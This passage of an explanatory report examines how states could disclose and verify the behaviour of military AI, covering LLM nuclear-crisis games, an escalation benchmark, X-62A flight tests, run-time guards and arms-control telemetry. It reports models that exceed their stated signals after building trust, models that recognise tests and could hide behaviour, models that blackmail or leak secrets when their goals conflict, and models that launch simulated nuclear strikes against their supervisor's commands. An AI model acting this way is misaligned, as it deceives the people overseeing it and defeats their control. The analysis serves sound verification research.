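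| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

Each action at 125 or above has a 5–15% chance of an accident that raises it by one to three steps. Only the side that took the action knows that the increase was accidental.

### What the log shows

Payne reports that 95% of the games saw the use of tactical nuclear weapons. He counts every action of 450 or more, which includes the threats at 850 and 950, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be lower. The models differed a good deal:

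| | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached 1000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions within 50 points of the signal | 71.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Actions further above the signal | 17.8% | 24.2% | 9.9% |
| Actions further below the signal | 10.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |

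No model chose any of the eight concessions in about 650 decisions, which is the most consistent pattern in the test record. The rules of the game may explain this, because the side that takes the less escalatory action loses territory, whereas real leaders can gain something from a compromise. So a rival might be wrong to conclude from this record that the adviser will never recommend giving ground.

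The figures on signals for Claude and GPT-5.2 are less reassuring than they look, because an action counts as matching a signal if the two are within 50 points on the ladder. A model that signals artillery exchanges at the border (60) and then launches an all-out conventional war (100) therefore counts as having done what it signalled.

Payne also found that Claude matched its signal in 84% of its actions below 200, but exceeded it in 70% of those between 200 and 500 and in 60% of those above 500. He interprets this as a strategy of building trust while the stakes are low and exploiting it later. That may be right, but he grouped the turns by action, and high actions are naturally the most likely to exceed a signal. In a real crisis, the rival hears the signal first and wants to know what action usually follows it, which these percentages don't show.

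GPT-5.2 never chose 1000, a full nuclear attack, but it reached that level in two games when accidents raised its choices of 725 and 950. Some of Payne's footnotes incorrectly give 1000 as its choice. A rival could make the same mistake when reading a military test record unless the log records the policy's choices separately from the running system's actions.

### Open-ended games and deadlines

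Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game:

| GPT-5.2 | Open-ended | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Average action | 78 | 200 |
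| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The averages of the other two models hardly changed. Claude's rose from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. A rival who had seen only the open-ended games would have forecast the average actions of two of the three models quite well and the third badly, and could not have known from those games which forecast would be wrong.

The deadline may not have caused the change. The deadline games also had different stories, and Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the two effects. One story included the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and another that all options must be considered, despite the nuclear taboo. The best evidence that the deadline mattered comes from a plainer scenario about mining rights, which go entirely to the side that holds more territory after 15 turns. In the last turn of one such game,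 GPT-5.2 was behind Claude. Its reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

### A benchmark of 380,000 answers

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, compiled a much larger record of single decisions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation in a crisis and 25 each concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to acquire nuclear weapons. In one scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal, and the model can recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike.

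The team turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying which country the model was advising and adding sentences that increased the pressure. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time.

In the escalation scenarios, nuclear threats or strikes made up between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of a model's answers. Almost all of these were threats, and strikes made up less than 2% of every model's answers. But a model's restraint in a crisis didn't extend to other nuclear questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

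Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose a nuclear strike in nearly 30,000 answers about escalation, whereas its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 450 or more in 86% of Payne's games. The difference could come from the newer version or from the test. GPT-5.2 was in both studies, so for that model only the test differs. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because a game offers many chances to use a weapon. If a model chose a strike in 2% of its decisions, independently each time, the chance of at least one strike in an 11-turn game (the average length with a deadline) would be

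1 − 0.98^11 = 20%

GPT-5.2 reached 450 or more in all eight of its deadline games. Some of those actions may have been threats, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a rival who relied on the benchmark would probably have expected more restraint.

### From tested to untested situations

Like the rival, each model in Payne's games had to forecast an opponent's next action from a record of its behaviour, in this case a log of what the opponent had signalled and done in the last five turns. Depending on the model, 51% to 66% of forecasts were within 50 points of the actual action, and 6% to 11% were at least 200 points too low.

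Before GPT-5.2's nuclear strike in the mining game, Claude noted that its opponent had acted as it signalled for five turns running, launching a major conventional offensive each time, and forecast another. The forecast was sensible given the log, but every turn in the log had been followed by another, and the strike came on the last turn. A test record shows what a policy does in the tested situations, and many different policies could have produced the same record. To predict what the policy will do in a new situation, a rival has to assume that the situation resembles the tested ones in the respects that matter to the policy. The record doesn't show which respects matter, and in this game one of them was probably whether another turn would follow.

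Small changes in wording can also change the answers. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to each escalation scenario, one describing a threat to the state's survival and one mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. Changing the country had a larger effect. Averaged over all models, the share was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. They also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. A new radar or a different coastline changes the inputs to a patrol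 boat's network in a comparable way, although that network doesn't process text.

The outcome of a simulated crisis also depends on the opponent. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in a scenario about keeping allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When it played Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base within 19 turns. GPT-5.2 never went beyond a test explosion in either game, so its conduct changed much less than the outcome. A rival who wants to forecast how a crisis will end therefore needs to know how both sides' systems behave together, which a record of one system alone can't show.

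A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, because it usually picks its words partly at random. In the benchmark, all five of a model's answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A short test record can miss this variation. For example, if a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, there is a 33% chance (0.8^5) that it never does so in five runs.

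### Systems that recognise a test

These problems arise even when a system behaves in tests as it would in service. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe a deeper problem in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A test record contains only what a model did while being tested, so a model that suppresses a hidden objective during tests produces the same record as a model without one. The record therefore can't prove that the objective is absent, however many tests it contains.

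The argument holds in full only if the model recognises every test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a system hides some forbidden behaviour. A system that hides it would show it in one out of 20 tests that it mistook for real service, and never in a test that it recognised. The system then passes 200 tests. If c is the chance that a hiding system gets through all 200, the rival's suspicion should become

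0.1 × c / (0.1 × c + 0.9)

| Share of tests that the system recognises | Chance that a hiding system passes all 200 | Rival's suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% | 0.0004% |
| 90% | 37% | 4% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

The value of a clean record depends heavily on how often systems recognise tests, which language models can do at least some of the time. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when their goals were in conflict, and distinguished tests from real use. It is hard to say how often models recognise tests, because a model can act on a suspicion that it is being tested without mentioning it.

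A model could easily recognise either nuclear study as an exercise, because Payne's countries are called State Alpha and State Beta and the benchmark offers a few lettered options. This could make the model's test record look better or worse than its real conduct. A model that treats a crisis as a game may launch missiles it would never advise a president to launch, so a rival who forecast from Payne's 95% might expect far too much aggression.

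Designers could train a small network aboard a boat to behave differently during tests, even though the network has no concept of a test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. A navy could do the same with a boat whose software detects the coordinates of its test range.

Seth and Sankarapu suggest looking inside the model, for example with a linear probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to a network's internal values to detect properties such as deception. In one experiment they cite, such probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and raised a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. But running a probe requires the weights, or at least a sealed computer that contains them, and the main attraction of a test record is that a state can disclose it without sharing the weights.

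### Claims that tests can support

The same paper concedes that behavioural tests are often enough for narrower claims. A single success proves that a system has a certain capability, and tests can also support a limit on how the system responds to specified disturbances. For a patrol boat, tests could show that it can track a fishing vessel at 4 km in heavy rain, or support the claim that moderate radar noise rarely makes it fire a flare. They would not be enough to show that the boat contains no secret instruction to attack.

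Seth and Sankarapu address the objection that aviation regulators manage with tests. They reply that aircraft fail in comparatively well-understood ways and that physics limits the conditions aircraft can encounter. A boat with a few sensors is more like an aircraft than like a language model in these respects, so a test record should predict the boat's behaviour better than Payne's games predict GPT-5.2's advice.

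Test records also have advantages over weights and specifications. They show how the policy behaved rather than how it was meant to behave, and they don't give a rival a copy of the policy to practise against. An officer can read them without knowing how a neural network works, and rival states have exchanged missile test data before.

But an honest record can harm the state that discloses it. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's opponents could see from the log that it usually held back, and several concluded that they could safely press harder. Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2. If a navy published tests in which its boats always gave way, a rival captain might learn to sail straight at them.

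### Letting the rival choose the tests

A state that picks the tests in its record can leave out those that make its model look bad. For example, a state that wanted GPT-5.2 to look restrained could have published only the open-ended games, and every entry would have been true. The obvious remedy is to let the rival state choose the tests. Seth and Sankarapu propose a similar rule for AI companies, under which a company should claim only what an outside verifier can check on test cases the verifier controls, and the verifier should publish the result even if the claim fails.

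Two navies could do this as follows. The discloser publishes a hash of the boat's network weights, so that it can't secretly retrain the network to fit the tests. The rival then submits 300 scenarios that the discloser has never seen. The discloser may refuse a few that would expose a secret, and both sides watch the complete system run the rest.

This would help most with untested situations, because the rival could ask about the ones it fears. A rival who thought of adding a deadline would have discovered that GPT-5.2 behaves differently under one. But somebody has to think of it, and 300 scenarios are a tiny sample of what can happen at sea. The list would also reveal what the rival worries about, so a rival planning to approach at night behind a merchant ship would probably not ask the other navy to test that.

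Changes in wording or sensor readings are easier to deal with. The two sides can run each scenario in several versions, as Jensen and colleagues did, to see which changes matter. Repeating the runs averages out most of the chance variation. With 100 runs instead of five, a rival can usually estimate a 20% rate to within about 4 percentage points.

The rival could also have his own officers or software steer the other ship. The resulting record would be more useful to him than one against the discloser's crews, but the sessions would also give his side practice against the policy. A few hundred sessions are far too few for the kind of training that beat KataGo, though a clever officer might learn something from them. Seth and Sankarapu would fix the verifier's computing budget in advance, partly to prevent this kind of search for weaknesses. Two navies could similarly agree on a maximum number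 of sessions.

A joint test set is much less effective at exposing hidden behaviour. The rival can make tests harder to recognise, for example by replaying sensor recordings from real patrols or by testing boats in service without notice, which would make a clean record stronger evidence of good behaviour. The rival can also test obedience directly by ordering the boat to hold its fire. This is worth doing even if the system seems well-behaved, because Xu and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Fujimoto and Benz, found that language models in simulations sometimes launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. But if the discloser has trained the boat to attack when it receives a certain radio message, the rival would have to guess that message to include it in the tests.

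## The X-62A flight tests: a learned air-combat policy inside a larger system

The language models in those simulations controlled only the game, but learned policies have flown a real fighter in mock dogfights. The aircraft is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. The first of these dogfights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The X-62A's policies are probably the best publicly documented learned military policies, although most of the documentation covers the system around them.

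### From a simulator to a crewed opponent

ACE began in 2019. Its first public test was the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, a simulated tournament with eight finalists. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second. Fifty times a second, it received the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, without any sensor error, and set the four main controls (aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle). It damaged its opponent by keeping it in a narrow cone in front of its own nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet:

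damage per second = (3000 − distance) / 2500

At 500 feet this gives 1 unit per second, and at 1,750 feet half a unit. An untrained network would almost never get an opponent into the cone, so the team added rewards for intermediate steps, such as pointing the nose closer to the opponent. They trained three networks, each with different rewards. One learned to get behind the opponent, and the other two learned mainly to shoot. A fourth network chooses between them ten times a second. Training took up to a month for each of the first three and up to a week for the fourth.

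The aiming reward for the two shooting networks depends on where the opponent is but not on which way it is facing, so they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. The complete program beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school 5–0, with many aggressive shots from the front and the side. Someone who had read the reward formulas could have guessed this style, but not the timing of any shot. A reward formula resembles a specification but is more closely tied to the network, because training adjusts the weights to score well on it.

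The Washington Times (2024) reported that the program that won the tournament also beat a pilot 5–0, but that its developers hadn't yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. For real flights, the ACE team trained and tested its policies on such rules, including collision avoidance and "clear avenues of fire", according to the Pentagon update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

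The first real flights took place in December 2022. Four developers each flew their own algorithms against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board who could take control. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) also used the aircraft that December to test policies for longer-range combat. AFRL counts 12 flights across the two programmes and says engineers could switch between the two programmes' algorithms in minutes.

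In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and then flew the aircraft nose to nose, within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during these dogfights, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

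The Pentagon's update reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and Kohler, writing for the Air Force, gives the same number. DARPA's announcement, *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), doesn't give a count.

### What the public was not told

Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won the dogfights. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's work on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but he may not have meant these flights.

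Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a promotional account by one of the four developers, gives some of the standards for live flight. The company expected its policy to win more than 90% of the engagements it started on the offensive and to lose fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. These percentages are targets, not results. Pilots would break off an exercise below 10,000 feet or within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

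DARPA and its contractors appear to have released neither the weights nor the flight logs. A rival who read all the public material would know that a learned policy can fly a fighter on training flights without an accident, but couldn't predict which way the aircraft would turn after passing an opponent.

### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what the X-62A tests had left out, including real sensors, jamming or other interference, and opponents who don't cooperate. In April 2026, the X-62A did use a real infrared sensor to find and intercept a live T-38 jet, and it made 27 such intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The sensor data was classified, so a rival couldn't reproduce the policy's inputs even if it had the policy's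 weights.

Another Lockheed policy learned missile evasion through billions of simulated missions and then flew more than 100 test points on the X-62A. In *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), The Aviationist expects this ability to matter more for the next generation of combat drones than for those now in development, such as Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A.

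The work is also moving to ordinary fighters. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that a policy had flown a standard F-16 with an added autonomy kit, under the VENOM programme. The pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. DARPA plans to use these aircraft in another programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, to test several policies together in combat beyond visual range.

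### The parts of the running system

On the X-62A, the learned policy is one part out of at least six:

| Part | What it does | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Chooses the manoeuvres | The general training method, but not the weights |
| Connecting software | Lets policies from different developers run on the aircraft | Its purpose |
| Flight controls | Turn commands into movements of the aircraft, within limits | Their general design |
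| Safety trips | Disconnect the policy near a limit | The number of limits and what a trip does |
| Training rules | Restrict height, separation and simulated shots | A few of the values |
| Safety pilot | Can disengage the policy at any time | That nobody had to during the dogfights |

The connecting software comes from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which describes it in *AI-Piloted Aviation*. The X-62A's flight controls can make it handle like a different aircraft, so the same command from the network may produce different manoeuvres on different days.

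A learned policy's behavior can also depend on the chip that runs it. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics chips. Over thousands of steps, these differences sometimes turned a simulated win into a loss. They suspected rounding, as in Jia and Rinard's experiments. To fix this, they cut the inputs to six decimal places and the actions to two during training. A rival who ran the weights from before this fix on a different chip could have predicted the wrong winner.

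### How a run-time guard works

A run-time guard sits between the network and the controls. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a function that takes the aircraft's state and the network's commanded action, and returns the action the aircraft carries out. If the commanded action is safe, the guard passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes a backup manoeuvre or adjusts the action just enough to make it safe.

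F-16s flown by human pilots already have an automatic guard against hitting the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The guard detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

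A guard has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. A wingman just over 30 metres away obeys the rule, but if it is closing fast enough, no manoeuvre can stop it from breaking the rule a moment later. The guard therefore needs to know from which states the backup manoeuvre still works. For a floor of 10,000 feet, a simple version is

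lowest safe height = 10,000 + v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed of descent, t is the delay before the aircraft responds and a is its upward acceleration when it pulls up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that t is half a second and a is 128 feet per second squared, about four times the acceleration of gravity. At a descent of 100 feet per second, the guard can wait until 10,089 feet. At 500 feet per second, it has to act at 11,227 feet.

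The formula has no term for the network, so the same guard works with any network, and engineers don't have to verify it again when they retrain the policy. But the guarantee depends on a correct model of the aircraft. If damage to a wing halves *a*, the aircraft in the steep dive will go almost 1,000 feet below the floor before it levels out.

The Air Current reports that the X-62A's safety trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says that after a trip things still seem to be going wrong at first and then slowly improve. Engineers proved the trip system in the late 1990s and did not change it when they installed machine learning.

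A learned policy has also flown the XQ-58A, an uncrewed aircraft with a simpler safeguard. Its computer limited each of the policy's commands to a permitted range. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, point out that the computer didn't check combinations of commands or take account of what had come before. A network could therefore make the aircraft swing further and further from side to side with commands that were each allowed. They also found that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the policy was doing, and that "autonomy mode" could be on when the policy wasn't in control.

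### A bound on conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules that their models may not follow. A run-time guard is a written rule that the machine executes, so a state that discloses one gives its rival more reliable information about how the system will behave, provided the guard works and is switched on.

A rival who has read only the guard learns a limit on the aircraft's conduct. Suppose the guard keeps the aircraft at least 1,000 feet from every other aircraft. (Shield AI lists this distance as a reason to break off an exercise but doesn't say that software enforced it.) One policy might turn away at ten miles, while another might chase the rival's patrol aircraft for an hour at 1,001 feet. The guard would permit both, so the rival couldn't tell which policy he would meet.

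Even this much disclosure helps a rival. If a state discloses that its combat drone can't go below 10,000 feet, a rival pilot will know he can escape by flying lower. He might also push the drone towards one of its limits, because the guard would then take over with a recovery manoeuvre he could predict.

The safeguards on a test aircraft are also weak evidence of the safeguards on a weapon. When a safety limit trips on the X-62A, control passes to a pilot in the cockpit, and a drone has no pilot aboard. Kendall has argued that a person who tries to intervene in air combat will lose, because a pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react and the AI needs about a microsecond. A state at war might therefore remove the override or loosen the limits. In April 2026, the Test Pilot School tested rules that keep autonomous aircraft within "user-established operational limits", according to EIN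 Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026). If users can set the limits, a disclosure has to include the current settings as well as the code.

A rival would care most about any safeguard on the weapons. The weapons in the ACE dogfights were simulated, and according to the Pentagon's update, the team trained and tested the policies to follow the rules for firing.

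### How much 21 clean flights can show

The most favourable case for the disclosing state would be that none of the 21 ACE flights contained a failure. The public accounts don't establish this, because Kohler's statement about the safety switch covers only the dogfights, and nobody has published how often the safety trips disconnected a policy.

If each flight has the same probability p of a failure, and the flights are independent, the probability of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

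(1 − p)^21 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 13.3%

With no failures in 21 flights, the 95% upper bound on the policy's failure rate is 13.3%. If the true rate were higher, 21 flights without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. The record therefore can't rule out a policy that fails in one flight out of eight.

For larger numbers of trials, the bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a policy fails in fewer than one flight in 10,000, a state would need about 30,000 flights without a failure. ACE flew 21 times in about ten months, and at that pace 30,000 flights would take nearly 1,200 years.

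The result also depends on what counts as a trial. If Lockheed's 27 intercepts were independent and every attempt succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 10.5%. But intercepts on the same flight share the same weather, target and software. If each of the eight flights counts as one trial instead, the bound rises to 31%. Lockheed's announcement doesn't say how many intercepts the aircraft attempted.

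Simulation can supply the missing trials. Shield AI says that its policies fly millions of simulated dogfights a day, so 30,000 would take less than an hour. Those trials would put an upper limit on the failure rate only in the simulator, and both DARPA and Shield AI found that real flights differ from simulated ones. A state could run the required number of trials in the simulator and use real flights to check the simulator's accuracy, but its rival would need access to both. Neither kind of trial covers every situation, and the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that AI components whose workings are hidden have "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

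### When the policy changes between flights

The calculation assumed that the failure rate stayed the same. The X-62A team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the learned policies, but Shield AI says its engineers refined its policy between flights. For example, pilots complained that the policy closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, so the engineers added a limit on closing speed to its training. The base can fly an updated policy in as little as 14 hours, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA*.

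If every flight used a different version, each with its own failure rate, the probability of a clean record would be

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₁)

Suppose the first 20 versions never fail and the last one fails half the time. The record will still be clean with a probability of 50%. A clean record does show that the average failure rate of the 21 versions is probably below 13.3%, but a rival will meet the latest version and not the average one. If he counts only the flights of that version, and every version flew equally often, he gets these bounds:

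| Versions flown | Flights of the latest version | 95% upper bound on its failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 13% |
| 3 | 7 | 35% |
| 7 | 3 | 63% |
| 21 | 1 | 95% |

The public accounts don't say how many versions flew. There were at least four, because four developers brought different algorithms.

Most of a policy's behaviour probably survives an update, so a team that knows what it changed can reasonably give earlier flights some weight. A rival doesn't know what changed, and can give those flights weight only by assuming that the update didn't affect the behaviour it fears. Even a change meant to improve a policy can do harm. For example, a rule that stopped the Go program KataGo from passing too early also forced it to make losing moves.

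The safety trips have stayed the same since before the first learned policy flew, so every flight adds to the evidence about them, whichever policy was in control. A state could therefore disclose its safety trips once and update the disclosure only when it changed them or their settings.

A disclosure about the policy itself needs a date and a version number, and it applies only until the next retraining. Two states could agree to repeat a fixed set of simulated scenarios after each update and publish any differences in the results. They could also agree to leave a policy unchanged for a year, but known faults would go uncorrected and a rival would have a year to practise exploiting them. Either arrangement would be difficult for an air force that wants to retrain its drones overnight after losing one to a new missile.

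## Missile telemetry and warhead templates: two disclosures between nuclear rivals

A missile design can stay in service for decades, so its flight-test records stay useful much longer than those of a policy that engineers retrain between flights. The United States agreed to exchange missile test records with the Soviet Union under one treaty and with Russia under another. Scientists have also worked out how a state could prove that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. Proving which weights a boat is running is a similar problem.

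### What a missile broadcasts

In a flight test, instruments on the missile take readings such as its acceleration, and a transmitter sends these readings, called telemetry, to the ground. A rival can receive them too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the rival can learn the missile's launch weight, its throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can deliver), how long the fuel burned, and how often the missile manoeuvred to release reentry vehicles, the bodies that carry the warheads.

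A state can hide all this by encrypting the broadcast. The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned encryption only where it impeded verification, and let the testing state decide which data that covered. START I, signed in 1991, required each side to take readings on board and broadcast all of them in almost every flight test of a long-range missile. It banned encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams and capsules that stored the readings for later recovery.

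The tester also had to hand over tapes of the broadcast within 50 days and let the rival acquire equipment to play them. Each tape held a long string of bits, which the rival could not interpret without further information. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, a copy of the official American commentary, the tester had to disclose where each reading was located in the stream and how to decode it. The tester had to name only the readings that showed acceleration, the separation of the stages and the release of reentry vehicles, so the rival could receive the other readings without learning what they measured.

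As an exception, the tester could store readings on board while a reentry vehicle fell through the atmosphere, because hot gas around the vehicle blocks radio signals. It had to broadcast other readings before and after, where possible, which helped the rival check that the tape was genuine. Another exception let each side encrypt some data about the front section in up to two tests a year of one existing missile type. Under the annex in the U.S. Department of State's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, the receiving state could not publish what it got, so these disclosures were to the rival alone.

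### From acceleration to payload

A rocket's acceleration is its thrust divided by its mass. With steady thrust, it therefore accelerates faster as it burns fuel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last stage accelerates at 20 metres per second squared when it ignites above the atmosphere and at 60 when its fuel runs out. Its mass has fallen to a third, so two-thirds of the starting mass was fuel:

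starting mass = fuel / (1 − 20/60)

If the rival estimates from the stage's size that it holds 6 tonnes of fuel, the starting mass is 9 tonnes, and 3 tonnes remain after the fuel has burned. If the empty stage weighs half a tonne, the payload is 2.5 tonnes.

START I limited throw-weight, so the parties needed this figure. They also needed to know how many warheads each type of missile could carry, because the treaty assigned a number to each type. The manoeuvres helped them estimate this, since a missile that manoeuvred as if to release ten reentry vehicles could probably carry ten, even if it released none in the test.

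### Five launches a year, then none

START I expired in December 2009. In the talks on its successor, New START, Russia resisted another exchange of telemetry. Russia was developing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones, so Russia would have revealed more. Under the compromise, the two sides exchanged telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five a year each, and dropped the general ban on encryption. They also excluded any data from the reentry vehicles, according to the treaty annex published by the U.S. Department of Defense.

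Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, said the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify the new treaty, which no longer limited throw-weight or counted warheads by what a missile had released in tests. The exchange was meant to build confidence. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, objected that Russia would probably provide telemetry from ageing missiles and encrypt the tests of new ones. A state could similarly mislead its rival by choosing which simulated crises to publish.

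Russia stopped participating in New START's transparency measures a year after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. When the treaty expired in February 2026, so did the duty to exchange telemetry, the inspections, the notifications and the promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. Both states still have the satellites, radars and listening posts that they would operate without any treaty, but either can now encrypt the telemetry from every test. The old tapes are still of some use. After START I expired, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that data from that treaty would remain valid for as long as the same weapons were in service.

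### The same physics in peace and war

The rival could predict a wartime flight from a test because the same physics governs both. The formula connecting thrust, fuel and payload has only a few unknown numbers, so the rival can work them out from a few telemetry tapes and apply them to every flight of that missile.

The testing state also had its own reason to test realistically. If it released three reentry vehicles in every test and then loaded ten warheads, its generals would have to rely on a missile that nobody had flown that way. A navy that discloses a learned policy can avoid this problem by testing the real network in a secret simulator as often as it likes and showing its rival a less aggressive one.

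Telemetry also had to show less than a policy's test record does, because it only had to show what the missile could do. It gave no information about when a leader would launch the missile, or at what target. A learned policy makes such decisions itself, so a rival state needs to predict its choices as well as its capabilities.

An armed boat's hull and engines are subject to the same physics in a test and in a battle, so a record of its top speed and turning circle is as informative as missile telemetry. Its neural network's weights also stay the same if nobody changes them, but no short formula connects what the network does in one situation to what it does in another, so testing it in a thousand situations isn't enough to predict what it will do in others.

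The closest counterpart to the rocket formula is a run-time guard, such as one that keeps an aircraft above 10,000 feet. This guard has a handful of settings, which a rival could measure from a few approaches to the limit. If the guard works and nobody alters it, the result also holds for untested flights. Fujimoto and Benz stress that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check for themselves. A rival's experts could measure a guard too, but they would learn only what the aircraft won't do.

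### Comparing warheads without seeing inside

Treaties have counted deployed warheads by the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. To verify warheads in storage, an inspector would have to tell a real one from a fake without learning how it is built. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) describes two methods. The inspector can check agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but then the host state knows exactly how much plutonium it can remove unnoticed. Or the inspector can compare the object's radiation signature with a template, the signature of a reference warhead.

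The signature would reveal secrets of the design, so engineers put the measuring instrument behind an information barrier. A computer compares the two signatures and turns on a green light for a match or a red one for a mismatch. The host must check that the machine leaks nothing else, and the inspector must check that the host hasn't rigged it to show green. Both jobs get harder as the machine gets more complex.

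Glaser and his co-authors wanted to avoid measuring the secret at all. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. They explain it with marbles. Alice has two bags of 40 marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that the bags hold the same number, without revealing that number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If those buckets held 712 marbles each, Bob now counts 752 in both. He knows that the bags match, but not how many of the 752 marbles came from a bag.

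*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) describes an inspection in which the inspector sends neutrons through an object onto an array of detectors. Dense material blocks more of the neutrons. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with the count needed to bring the reference warhead's reading up to a fixed total, such as 5,000. If 1,800 neutrons would get through the reference warhead at one spot, the host preloads 3,200. A matching warhead brings every detector to about 5,000, so the inspector sees a blank image. If someone has removed plutonium and 2,300 neutrons get through, the detector shows 5,500. The excess of 500 is easy to detect because chance variation is only about √5000, or 71.

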